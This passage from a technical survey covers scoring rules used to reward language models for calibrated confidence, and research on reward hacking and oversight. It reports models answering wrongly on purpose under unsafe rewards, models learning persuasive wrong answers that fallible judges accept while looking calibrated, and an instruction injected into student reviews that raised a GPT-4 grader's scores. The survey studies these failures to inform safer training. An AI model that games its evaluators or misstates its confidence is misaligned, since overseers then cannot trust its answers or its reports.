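The incentive to give up did not predict the loss of accuracy on every dataset. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the doubled Brier term cut accuracy to below 0.1 percent even on the easy third, where correctness-only training reached 53 percent. On BigMath, the other mathematics set, it lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point on the hard third, where correctness-only training reached only 32 percent and giving up should often have earned a higher reward.

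One possible explanation is that training adjusts a model in small steps. Under the doubled Brier term, G(p) is lowest at p = 0.25, so a model that is right 40 percent of the time earns more by becoming slightly more accurate, although it would also earn more by giving up. If it seldom tries giving up, it may keep improving. Tan and colleagues leave the question of when hacking occurs to future work.

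### Making the log score safe

Keeping the stated confidence strictly between 0 and 1 removes the log score's infinite penalties. Tan and colleagues asked for a whole number from 0 to 100 and converted it to a confidence between 1/202 and 201/202, so the largest possible penalty was ln 202, or about 5.3.

Clipping alone did not prevent the collapse in accuracy, since the log reward in the table already used these limits. When the researchers also divided the log score by ln 202, the largest penalty became 1, and the reward was safe at every confidence the model could state. Accuracy on hard HotpotQA-Modified questions was then 20.9 percent, almost the same as with correctness alone.

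How much the log score must shrink depends on the limits on stated confidence. Bani-Harouni and colleagues use limits of 0.001 and 0.999. If the reward also influenced the choice of answer, a right answer would need a bonus of at least ln 999, or about 6.9, to make the full log score safe with those limits.

### Safe rewards that favour one kind of error

A safe reward has its maximum at the honest report, but training may stop short of the maximum, and safe rewards differ in how much they penalise overstating confidence compared with understating it. For a model with a 0.7 chance of being right, stating 0.9 lowers the expected RLCR reward by 0.04, and so does stating 0.5. Drawing Kalai and colleagues' thresholds uniformly produces a reward that Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid. For a stated confidence q, it gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. For the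 same model, stating 0.9 lowers this expected reward by about 0.13, while stating 0.5 lowers it by only about 0.05. Tan and colleagues also construct safe rewards with the opposite bias, which penalise overstating confidence less than understating it.

Researchers trained models with eight rewards, ordered from those that tolerate overconfidence to those that tolerate underconfidence. The models' errors mostly followed that order. On BigMath, correctness-only training produced the most overconfident model, while RLCR and the hybrid produced well-calibrated ones. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath-103K, which the researchers attribute to the model's many badly formatted responses.

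A developer who fears false certainty might therefore choose the hybrid, but it reduced accuracy. On DeepMath-103K, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy with the hybrid was 33 percent on easy questions and 29 percent on hard ones, compared with 53 and 42 percent under correctness-only training. RLCR was only about two points below correctness-only training on each. A weak incentive may explain part of the hybrid's drop, because when p is small, an honest attempt earns about p²/2 under the hybrid, half of what it earns under RLCR. Deliberate failure doesn't explain the drop, since the hybrid satisfies the strict definition of a non-hackable reward.

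### How the training method can distort a proper score

Even a safe reward can produce false certainty if the training method changes the reward before using it. Many developers train reasoning models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares a group of responses to the same question. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the response's advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that response.

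Dividing every reward by the same constant would be harmless, but the divisor in GRPO can depend on the outcome. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows what happens when a model predicts a chance event and a single outcome is used to score all the predictions in a group.

Suppose the event has a probability of 0.7, the model samples three reports (0.6, 0.7 and 0.8), and we grade them with the Brier score. The table gives each report's average advantage with and without the division.

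| Report | Score if yes | Score if no | Average advantage, no division | Average advantage, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.16 | −0.36 | −0.003 | −0.54 |
| 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | +0.007 | +0.11 |
| 0.8 | −0.04 | −0.64 | −0.003 | +0.43 |

GRPO's division by the spread of the scores gives the exaggerated report the highest advantage, which the honest report would otherwise have. The scores are more spread out when the event doesn't happen, so GRPO divides by 0.114 in that case and by 0.049 when the event happens. This makes the penalty for exaggerating smaller relative to the reward.

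The same thing happens under any smooth, strictly proper score when the reports in a group are close together. Raising a report r slightly gains an amount proportional to 1 − r if the event happens and loses an amount proportional to r if it doesn't. Honesty is optimal because the amounts depend on r in this way, but dividing by the spread of the group's scores makes them equal. The net incentive to raise the report is then p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 whatever r is, the same as under the linear score.

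Bereket and Leskovec observed this overconfidence in a test with 10,000 artificial yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own probability of a yes. They used the log score and a minimal model that could report any whole percentage from 1 to 99. With GRPO, the model learned to report 1 percent for every category with a true probability below one half and 99 percent for every category above it. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards. Accuracy was 75 percent in both cases, so tracking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

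Bereket and Leskovec then trained Qwen3-4B on results from a real gene-editing experiment to predict whether reducing one gene's activity would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity in cells. The model's ECE was 0.292 with standard GRPO and 0.036 when GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation. PPO and RLOO, which also don't divide by the standard deviation, reached 0.038 and 0.040. Bereket and Leskovec calculated a similar bias for the Brier score but did not train a model with it.

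The problem should be milder in RLCR, where each response has its own answer. A group can then contain both right and wrong answers, which makes the divisor depend less on any single outcome. The distortion should be strongest on questions where the responses are all right or all wrong. Leaving out the division is a simple precaution, which Tan and colleagues took in their experiments.

### Accuracy against calibration

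Damani and colleagues found that RLCR lowered accuracy by at most about a point on tests that resembled the training questions. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) found larger drops on harder tests. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and programming and compared correctness-only training, RLCR and their own method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO). AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

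| Test | Correctness only: accuracy, ECE | RLCR: accuracy, ECE | DCPO: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 40.0%, 0.52 | 32.8%, 0.22 | 41.6%, 0.19 |
| Average of five mathematics tests | 57.4%, 0.37 | 56.5%, 0.14 | 60.8%, 0.13 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 32.0%, 0.39 | 26.7%, 0.23 | 31.4%, 0.22 |

RLCR's seven-point loss on AIME amounts to about two problems, because the competition has only 30. Averaged over the five mathematics tests, RLCR scored less than a point below a model trained only for correctness that also had to state its confidence. Asking that model for a confidence lowered its average by three points, from 60.4 percent.

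Ma and colleagues argue that improving accuracy and improving calibration conflict during training. Suppose a model is overconfident on average but tends to be more confident when it is right. A training step that improves accuracy makes right responses more common. Because these come with higher confidence, average confidence rises, but calibration requires it to fall. They derive from this that the update that most improves accuracy partly opposes the one that most improves calibration.

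But their calculation counts only the change in confidence. The same step also raises accuracy, which narrows the gap between the two. When probability shifts from wrong responses to right ones, accuracy rises by the full amount of the shift, and average confidence by at most that much. If we measure miscalibration as the squared gap between average confidence and accuracy, and count both changes, the conflict disappears. RLCR's weak incentive to improve on hard questions may explain the AIME result just as well.

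DCPO separates the two goals within a single training run. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then its confidence. The correctness reward adjusts only the reasoning and answer, and a second reward adjusts only the stated confidence. Training therefore does not reinforce a deliberately wrong answer for being easy to predict. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation but kept the rest of the method, average accuracy on the mathematics tests fell from 60.8 to 57.3 percent and the ECE doubled from 0.13 to 0.26. This result is better evidence for separating the rewards than the theoretical argument.

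Tan and colleagues point out that the confidence reward in DCPO is not a proper score. The reward is minus the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target. The target is a weighted average of the share of right answers in the group and the response's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the two have equal weight and the model is right on 70 percent of its attempts at a question. The target is then about 0.85 after a right answer and 0.35 after a wrong one. If the model can't tell which of its answers are right, its best report is about 0.85, because the expected absolute difference is smallest at the more common target, not at the average. Ma and colleagues' proof that DCPO leads to accurate confidence assumes a strictly proper score, so it doesn't cover the reward they used.

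## What does the score elicit when the evaluator makes mistakes?

The models in the last section gave wrong answers on purpose even though the evaluator graded them correctly. Real evaluators also make mistakes. When they do, a proper score still rewards a model for honestly reporting the probability that the evaluator will record its answer as correct, which can differ from the probability that the answer is correct.

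### The verdict in place of the truth

Suppose the evaluator accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a right one with probability b. If an answer has probability p of being right, the evaluator accepts it with probability

v = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

The reward depends only on the evaluator's verdict, so the usual proof applies with v, the probability that the evaluator judges the claim true, in place of p, the probability that the claim is true. The model's best report is therefore v. If p = 0.3 and the evaluator accepts false claims with probability a = 0.2 and rejects true ones with probability b = 0.1, the best report is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. A model that reports 0.3 instead gets an expected Brier score that is worse by 0.0121.

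With these error rates, the best report lies between 0.2 and 0.9. It is higher than p, the chance of being right, when p is below two thirds, and lower than p when p is above two thirds.

A developer who measures calibration with the same evaluator will not notice that the stated confidence is too high. The evaluator accepts 41 percent of the answers with a stated confidence of 0.41, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. Only an independent check would show that 30 percent of those answers are right.

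Even a simple checking program can make mistakes that change what the score elicits. On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the answer key exactly. The answer "New York City" would be marked wrong if the key had "New York", so RLCR trained the model to state the probability that its answer matched the key exactly.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the developer knows a and b, and they are the same for every answer, the repair is simple arithmetic. Subtracting a from the report and dividing by 1 − a − b turns 0.41 back into 0.3. Liu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, build the correction into the score instead, so that reporting p is the best strategy. For any strictly proper score S, the respondent receives

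R(r, accepted) = [(1 − a)·S(r, 1) − b·S(r, 0)] / (1 − a − b)

R(r, rejected) = [(1 − b)·S(r, 0) − a·S(r, 1)] / (1 − a − b)

To see why this works, suppose the answer is right. The evaluator accepts it with probability 1 − b and rejects it with probability b. Averaging the two payments with these probabilities cancels the S(r, 0) terms and leaves S(r, 1). If the answer is wrong, the same calculation leaves S(r, 0). On average, the respondent therefore gets the score that a perfect evaluator would have given.

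The table applies the formula to the Brier score in the example above, where the honest report is 0.3 and the evaluator accepts 41 percent of such answers.

| Report | Score if accepted | Score if rejected | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.547 | +0.024 | −0.210 |
| 0.41 | −0.374 | −0.117 | −0.222 |

The honest report now does better, and its average of −0.21 is what it would earn from a perfect evaluator.

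The correction makes scores noisier, because their variance grows as 1/(1 − a − b)². Telling an honest report of 0.7 from an exaggerated 0.8 takes about 340 questions with a perfect evaluator, about 700 with a surrogate score and the error rates above, and about 40,000 with a surrogate score and a = b = 0.45. If a and b add up to 1, the verdict carries no information about the truth and no correction is possible.

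*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same correction to RLVR, where the model states no confidence. If the error rates are constant, an answer's average reward is v, and v rises with p as long as a and b add up to less than 1. The most reliable answer is therefore still the best choice, and the evaluator's mistakes only weaken the training signal. When the model also states a confidence, the same mistakes change which report is best.

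Cai and colleagues replace each verdict, coded 1 or 0, with (verdict − a)/(1 − a − b). They point out that GRPO would cancel this correction, because it standardises the rewards within each group, which removes any constant shift or rescaling. They therefore pass the corrected values directly to the model update.

### When the rates are unknown or uneven

If the developer uses the wrong error rates, the surrogate score elicits the wrong report. Suppose the true rates are still a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, and p is 0.3. A developer who believes a is 0.1 elicits a report of 0.39, and one who believes it is 0.3 elicits 0.18.

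The most direct way to estimate the rates is to have people check a sample of the verdicts. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, show that agreement among evaluators can replace this check under certain conditions. Suppose three graders with the same error rates judge every answer, and a share π of the answers is right. Then:

- One grader accepts an answer with probability π(1 − b) + (1 − π)a.
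- Two graders both accept it with probability π(1 − b)² + (1 − π)a².
- All three accept it with probability π(1 − b)³ + (1 − π)a³.

The developer can observe these three frequencies and solve for π, a and b, but must also know whether more than half of the answers are right. Without that fact, graders who reversed every verdict could produce the same frequencies. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes how organisers used surrogate scores for forecasts on questions that would never resolve, estimating error rates from the participants' own predictions.

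The method assumes that graders err independently once the truth is fixed. If all three graders always make the same mistakes, the three frequencies are equal and the equations give a = b = 0, so the developer would wrongly conclude that the graders are perfect.

Language-model graders tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) predicted the accuracy of juries of similar models by assuming that their errors were independent. The predictions were off by a median of 8 percentage points on one dataset and 9 on another, but by less than 1 on both after correcting for shared errors. Using better models may not help, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a finding by Goel and colleagues that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable.

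Even when the average error rates are correct, the surrogate score can reward inaccurate reports if the evaluator makes more mistakes on some questions than on others. Suppose it accepts wrong answers 5 percent of the time on one kind of question and 35 percent on another, for an average of 20 percent. If a model's answers have a 0.3 chance of being right on both kinds, it maximizes its expected score by reporting 0.15 on the first kind and 0.45 on the second. These reports average 0.3, so checking the overall average would not reveal the problem.

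Cai and colleagues tested uneven errors by setting the false-rejection rate at 5 percent for some problem and answer formats and 45 percent for others, while keeping the false-acceptance rate at 20 percent. Uncorrected training lowered the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on six mathematics tests from 20.3 to 17.6 percent, and training with the correction raised it to 31.2 percent. A rough correction can therefore still help a model learn to answer correctly, though the experiment did not measure stated confidence.

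*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes handling uneven evaluation errors by allowing different error rates for different kinds of output. This works only for differences that the developer knows to look for.

### When the model chooses what the evaluator sees

Surrogate scores are proper if, once the truth is fixed, the evaluator's verdict is independent of the respondent's private information. Weather forecasting meets this condition because a rain gauge's errors don't depend on what the forecaster knows. The condition may not hold for a language model, because the model writes the answer that the evaluator judges, and some ways of writing a wrong answer are more convincing than others.

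Suppose a model trained with RLCR can choose between a plain answer and a persuasive one. An answer that the evaluator accepts with probability v gets an average reward of at most v².

| | Plain answer | Persuasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Chance that the evaluator accepts it | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Expected reward, perfect evaluator | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Expected reward, actual evaluator | 0.38 | 0.64 |
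| Expected reward, surrogate correction | 0.36 | 0.73 |

The model scores highest by giving the persuasive answer with a confidence of 0.8. The evaluator accepts eight in ten such answers, so the model looks well calibrated, although only two in ten are right. Damani and colleagues' theorem still holds with "accepted" in place of "right". The model chooses the answer the evaluator is most likely to accept and honestly states the probability of acceptance as its confidence.

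RLVR would also favour the persuasive answer, by 0.80 to 0.62, so the confidence reward does not create this problem. But a user of the RLCR model sees the wrong answer reported with high confidence, and the developer's calibration tests support that confidence.

In the last row of the table, the developer corrects for error rates of a = 0.2 and b = 0.1. Those rates are right for the plain answer, so its reward returns to 0.36. They are far too low for the persuasive answer, and the correction converts its acceptance rate of 0.80 into an estimated 0.86 chance of being right. The surrogate score therefore increases the persuasive answer's advantage.

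This kind of persuasion can be very simple. Cai and colleagues cite tests in which language-model judges accepted 35 to 67 percent of wrong answers that began with a phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step". Reinforcement learning makes anything that raises the acceptance rate more common, so a model can learn such a phrase without intending to deceive.

### How often language-model judges err

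Developers use language models as judges where exact matching is too crude, for instance to grade legal answers. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a model judge's verdicts on legal answers with those of human raters:

| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge agreed with the humans 88 percent of the time. It accepted about 3 percent of the answers the humans considered wrong (0.9 out of 28.0) and rejected 15 percent of those they considered right (10.8 out of 72.0). It sometimes rejected answers that were consistent with the facts but not specific enough. If these rates held for every answer, a model with a 0.9 chance of being right would maximize its expected score by reporting 0.77.

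Other judges err in the opposite direction. *SLMJury* (2026) found that its three best small judges made 60 to 65 percent of their errors by accepting a wrong answer. In mathematics, the judges sometimes rejected correct solutions that used unusual notation or derivations.

The direction of the errors can also depend on the prompt. *UDHRBench* (2026) tested whether model judges could recognise responses that conflict with human rights. Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable responses, while another judge did the reverse. Fanar's missed violations outnumbered its false alarms by about fourteen to one with one prompt and twenty to one with another. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt reduced the ratio to about five to one. Error rates measured with one prompt may be useless if the wording changes.

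Judges also respond to features unrelated to quality. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* swapped the order of two answers and found that the judge changed its choice in 32 percent of cases with the small model Qwen3-1.7B and in 12 to 15 percent with several MiniMax models. The rate of bias towards answers with meaningless padding was 55 percent for the small model and about 13 percent for the MiniMax models. More accurate judges were less biased, but neither bias disappeared.

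*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested twelve kinds of bias and found that even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several of them. That model dates from early 2025, so current judges may do better. The biases that remain matter for training if the model being trained can find them.

Rule-based checkers are not always the safer choice. Cai and colleagues cite an analysis in which more than 38 percent of the mathematics answers that a rule-based checker rejected were in fact right. (This is a share of the rejections, so it is not the false-rejection rate b, which is a share of the right answers.)

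Even so, rule-based rewards worked better than language-model judges in their training experiments. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 41.1 percent accuracy with a rule-based checker and 29.6 percent with a language-model judge. Llama-3.2-3B started at 12.6 percent and ended at 15.9 percent with the checker and 8.7 percent with the judge.

Combining the two gave the best results. A small language model rechecked a random sample of the checker's rejections to keep a running estimate of the false-rejection rate. A second form of correction, which needs only that rate, then raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 43.1 percent and that of Llama-3.2-3B to 17.3 percent.

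### Proper scores for free text

A proper score needs a probability and an outcome, but much of what evaluators judge is prose. *Elicitation GPT* (Wu and Hartline, 2024) uses a language model to turn text into something a proper score can be applied to. Wu and Hartline tested the method on university courses in which students reviewed each other's homework and the instructor graded the reviews.

For each homework problem, their system, ElicitationGPT, works as follows:

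1. It summarises the instructor's reviews of several submissions as a list of points, such as whether the base case of a proof is correct.
2. It records whether each instructor review is positive or negative on each point. The frequencies give a prior probability for every point.
3. It records whether the student's review agrees with each point, disagrees, or does not mention it.
4. It compares the student's record with the instructor's record for the same submission and applies a proper score.

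Wu and Hartline assume that a student either knows the truth about a point or knows nothing beyond the prior. Not mentioning a point counts as "I don't know". Suppose a point holds for 25 percent of submissions. A student who says that it holds receives 1 if the instructor agrees and 0.33 if not. A student who says that it doesn't hold receives 0.67 if the instructor agrees and 0 if not. A student who doesn't mention it receives 0.5.

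With no knowledge of the submission, all three choices earn 0.5 on average, so guessing brings no advantage. A student who knows the truth earns more by stating it, especially when it is surprising. (The paper's formula for this score interchanges the payments for the two kinds of wrong statement. As printed, it would reward uninformed students for always naming the commoner outcome.)

If the language model reads every text perfectly, the whole procedure is proper, meaning the student does best by truthfully describing what they expect the instructor to say. The score therefore also elicits any mistakes the student expects the instructor to make.

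If the language model makes errors, a weaker guarantee still holds. A student who has not looked at the submission cannot expect to score higher than by answering "I don't know", whatever tricks the review contains. A trick may change what the model extracts from the student's review, but not the record of the instructor's review or the fixed formula that produces the final score. The theorem does not cover students who have read the submission and also try to manipulate the model.

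The comparison with human graders used GPT-4 and three classes of 12 to 24 students. Wu and Hartline ranked the students by their average review score and compared this ranking with two others, one based on the instructor's scores for the same reviews and one based on overall course grades. In the table, 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. "Direct" means GPT-4 compared the two reviews and chose a score itself.

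| Class | Match with instructor's scores: ElicitationGPT, direct | Match with course grades: ElicitationGPT, direct, instructor |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms 1 | 0.65, 0.84 | 0.65, 0.58, 0.55 |
| Algorithms 2 | 0.65, 0.73 | 0.63, 0.46, 0.48 |
| Mechanism design | 0.63, 0.43 | 0.59, 0.43, 0.47 |

Direct grading was closer to the instructor's scores in two of the three classes. ElicitationGPT was closer to the course grades in all three, and closer than the instructor's own scores were. These differences are uncertain because there were so few students, and the table shows the most consistent of four scoring rules. Without the filter for important topics, ElicitationGPT's match with course grades was only 0.27 in the second algorithms class. The method also needs a capable language model. With GPT-3.5, its match with the instructor's scores fell to 0.18 and 0.11 in the two algorithms classes.

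Direct grading was easy to manipulate. Wu and Hartline added an instruction to each student's review that asked for a slightly higher score and claimed the request was not malicious. The average score rose by 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the prompt had warned GPT-4 about such attempts. Surrogate scores can't correct this kind of error because it depends directly on what the respondent writes.

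### Does arguing for the truth pay?

If an evaluator can be persuaded, its average accuracy doesn't show whether it gives a model a reason to be truthful. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates this with a judge that believes whatever answer the model chooses to defend. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer more than 90 percent of the time in their test, so this judge would be very accurate, even though a lie would score exactly as well as the truth.

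One proposed measure is the agent score difference, which is the model's score when it argues for the true answer minus its score when it argues for a false one. The two arguments are made in separate runs because the judge may hear different things in each case. Suppose the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 after hearing the model argue for it, and gives the false answer 0.6 after hearing the model argue for that one. The difference in log scores is then ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29. A positive difference means that the model scores higher by arguing for the true answer. For a judge that believes everything it is told, the difference is zero.

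The experiment used 100 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, each with a plausible wrong answer. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and stronger models, some of them with a calculator, did the arguing. The researchers compared four arrangements:

- Naive judge: the judge decides without hearing any argument.
- Propaganda: the judge reads one argument for one answer.
- Consultancy: the judge hears one side but can ask it questions.
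- Debate: two models argue for opposite answers.

They used a version of the Brier score for the results, under which the largest possible difference is 2.

| Arrangement | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Naive judge | 1.24 |
| Propaganda | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |

True answers scored higher on average than false ones in every arrangement, but most of this advantage disappeared when the judge could question a single adviser. Sudhir and colleagues conclude that the interaction made the judge easier to manipulate. The advantage was largest with debate, but only slightly larger than when the judge heard from no one. The number of turns made no significant difference, possibly because the problems were simple.

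In debate, the truth had a larger advantage when the models were more persuasive, whereas consultancy showed no clear trend. This is encouraging for debate, but the evidence comes from a handful of models and a single weak judge.

The researchers also told the models to argue for false answers, whereas a model trained against the judge could search for more convincing falsehoods. Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work should measure the worst case as well as the average, since a single false answer that the judge accepts could do serious harm.

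## Can reports be scored when no answer key exists?

Nobody can look up the correct opinion of a restaurant, and a forecast for the year 2100 won't have an outcome for decades. Peer prediction scores such reports against other respondents' reports instead of an answer key. The evaluator doesn't need to know the truth, but each respondent's best answer depends on how the others answer.

### Predicting a peer's answer

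Paying people for agreeing with each other, the obvious scheme, fails because it can reward false reports. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives a simple example. A product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. Users have a good experience 85 percent of the time with a high-quality product and 45 percent of the time with a low-quality one. If Ann has a bad experience, she will think the product is probably of low quality, but there is still a 54 percent chance that the next user, Bob, will have a good experience. If her pay depends on matching Bob's report and she expects him to be honest, she will say that her experience was good.

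Their alternative has four steps:

1. Ann reports "good" or "bad".
2. The organiser works out from her report how likely Bob is to say "good". The probability is 0.71 if she said "good" and 0.54 if she said "bad".
3. Bob makes his own report.
4. Ann receives the log score of the organiser's forecast.

The table gives Ann's expected score if Bob is honest.

| Ann's experience | She says "good" | She says "bad" |
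|---|---|---|
| Good | −0.60 | −0.67 |
| Bad | −0.76 | −0.69 |

Honesty is best in both rows. Ann's report determines which forecast of Bob's answer the organiser will score, and a strictly proper score is highest on average for the forecast she believes. She doesn't have to calculate anything herself.

The argument needs several assumptions:

- Ann, Bob and the organiser start with the same probabilities.
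- Ann's experience changes what she should expect Bob to say.
- Once the quality of the product is fixed, the two experiences are independent.
- Ann wants the highest average score and knows nothing else that would help her predict Bob's report.
- Bob is honest.

The fourth assumption fails easily. Miller and colleagues describe an economist on a review panel who has some idea what the computer scientists will think of a proposal. If her score depends on a computer scientist's report, she may do better by moving her own report closer to what she expects the computer scientist to say. Miller and colleagues suggest asking each reviewer to rate the proposal separately from each discipline's point of view.

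### Why agreement can pay as well as honesty

Honesty is a Nash equilibrium in this game, meaning nobody gains by being the only one to change strategy. There are other equilibria. If Bob calls every product good, Ann's best response is to do the same, and each earns ln 0.71, or −0.34, per product. They average −0.63 if both are honest, so they earn more by ignoring the products. Always saying "bad" is also an equilibrium, but it earns them less than honesty, at −0.77.

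Honesty also takes effort. If Bob is honest and Ann says "good" without trying the product, she averages −0.656, only 0.024 less than if she had tried it and reported honestly. Miller and colleagues would multiply all the payments until this difference makes up for the effort. If trying a product takes a dollar's worth of Ann's time, each point of score must be worth more than about $41. But at that rate, if Ann and Bob both always say "good", each gains about $12 per product in addition to the dollar saved.

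One defence against collusion is to take each rater's payment out of another rater's, so that the payments always add up to zero. The raters as a group then can't profit from colluding, but they don't lose by it either, and they still save the effort of judging. Miller and colleagues also suggest choosing each rater's peer at random after the reports are in. This makes it harder for Ann to strike a deal with Bob, but it doesn't help if all the raters habitually say "good".

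### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Miller and colleagues' organiser has to know the starting probabilities. The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, does without them by asking each respondent for two things: an answer, and a prediction of how everyone will answer. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, give the score for answer k as

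ln(xₖ/yₖ) + Σ xⱼ ln(zⱼ/xⱼ)

Here xₖ is the share of respondents who gave answer k, yₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and the z's are the respondent's own predictions. The first part, the information score, is positive when an answer is more common than people predicted. The second part is highest when the respondent's predictions match the actual shares.

Here are the information scores for the product example, with a large group of honest users.

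| Quality | Share saying "good" | Typical prediction | Score for "good" | Score for "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 85% | 68% | +0.22 | −0.73 |
| Low | 45% | 61% | −0.30 | +0.38 |

Ann, who had a bad experience, thinks that about 46 percent of users will say "bad". Users with good experiences predict only 29 percent. She therefore expects "bad" to be more common than users predict on average. Her expected information score is +0.15 if she reports "bad" and −0.19 if she reports "good".

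If the respondents share the same starting probabilities and the group is large enough, honest answers and honest predictions are an equilibrium, but again not the only one. When the two parts of the score have equal weight, the group's scores add up to zero whatever its members do. A group in which everyone says "good" and predicts that everyone will say it therefore gets the same total as an honest group. If everyone reverses their answers, they also score exactly as well as if everyone were honest.

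### Comparing answers across several tasks

If raters judge several products, a scoring rule can remove the reward for always giving the same answer. In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed rewarding two raters for giving the same rating to the same product and penalizing them for giving the same rating to different products. In the example, honest raters agree 62.5 percent of the time about the same product and 54.5 percent of the time about two different products, so their average reward is 0.08. Raters who always say "good" agree all the time in both cases, so their reward is zero.

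For yes-or-no reports, no other pair of strategies earns more than honesty under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. In 2016, Shnayder and colleagues extended the approach to questions with more than two possible answers. Their version guarantees that honesty earns at least as much as any other strategy, and strictly more than any strategy that ignores the task. Two raters who both reverse every answer agree just as often as honest raters and still earn 0.08 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, although Mytsyk and colleagues suggest scoring across tasks as a way to rule out reversed answers.

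*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule with a stronger guarantee, taken from work by Kong. The rule splits the tasks into two batches and, within each batch, counts how often the two raters gave each pair of answers. A batch's score is the number of yes-yes pairs times the number of no-no pairs, minus the number of yes-no pairs times the number of no-yes pairs. The reward is the product of the two batch scores. No strategy gives a rater a higher expected reward than honesty, whatever the peer does, although reversing every answer ties with honesty here too.

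These rules assume that the tasks are similar and that raters treat them all alike. They can also reward raters for agreeing about something they weren't asked to judge. Suppose two raters judge each product only by its packaging, which is attractive half the time. They always agree when rating the same product and agree half the time when rating different ones, so Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule pays them 0.5, about six times as much as honest users. Shnayder and Parkes studied coordination on such "low-information signals" in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, simulating payments on three million peer assessments from edX, an online course platform. In a course, essay length could be such a signal.

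### What people do when paid this way

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) ran the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction, in which people played a repeated game against each other in real time. The players coordinated on uninformative answers. Repeated play makes this easier because everyone can see which habits are rewarded.

Other tests have gone better. People reported truthfully in experiments by Shaw and colleagues (2011), John and colleagues (2012) and Faltings and colleagues (2014). *Swissnoise* (Garcin and Faltings, 2014) compared peer prediction with prediction markets on an online polling platform and found that peer prediction could perform about as well. A more recent online experiment with a mechanism called peer betting found that the payments got people to gather information at a cost to themselves. Strangers answering a public poll have few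 chances to settle on a shared strategy, which may explain part of the difference. The mechanisms also differed, so the experiments don't isolate the cause.

### Forecasting the forecasters

Reciprocal scoring applies peer prediction to questions that will not resolve in time, or at all. Forecasters in one group predict the typical forecast of another skilled group, and their score depends on how close they come. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the idea as a Schelling point, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it. If each group expects the other to aim for accuracy, the most accurate forecast is the natural one for both to choose.

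In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method on questions whose answers became known. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to a proper score based on the outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a control group.

The experiment shows that forecasters can coordinate on accuracy without being told to agree on anything else. But the rule doesn't reward knowledge that the other group lacks. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a probability of 0.10 and expects the other group to say 0.03. If the score is minus the squared distance from the other group's forecast, her best report is 0.03, and reporting 0.10 lowers her expected score by about 0.005, so her evidence reaches the organiser only if she thinks the others have it too.

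*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposed reciprocal scoring as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores for long-range scenarios. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 adopted it. Participants gave their own probabilities of human extinction by various dates and also predicted what other participants would say. For the distant dates, only the predictions about other participants can be scored soon. Those scores measure how well a forecaster understands the others' opinions, but not whether those opinions are right.

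### Peer scores as a reward for language models

A developer can sample as many answers from a language model as the budget allows, so peers are easy to find. Mytsyk and colleagues used the Bayesian truth serum, without an answer key, to train models against sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Each prompt contained a true-or-false question and a user's opinion about it. The model, SmolLM3-3B, answered 64 times and also predicted the percentage of people who would answer "true". The 64 responses served as the respondents, and their Bayesian truth serum scores were the reward.

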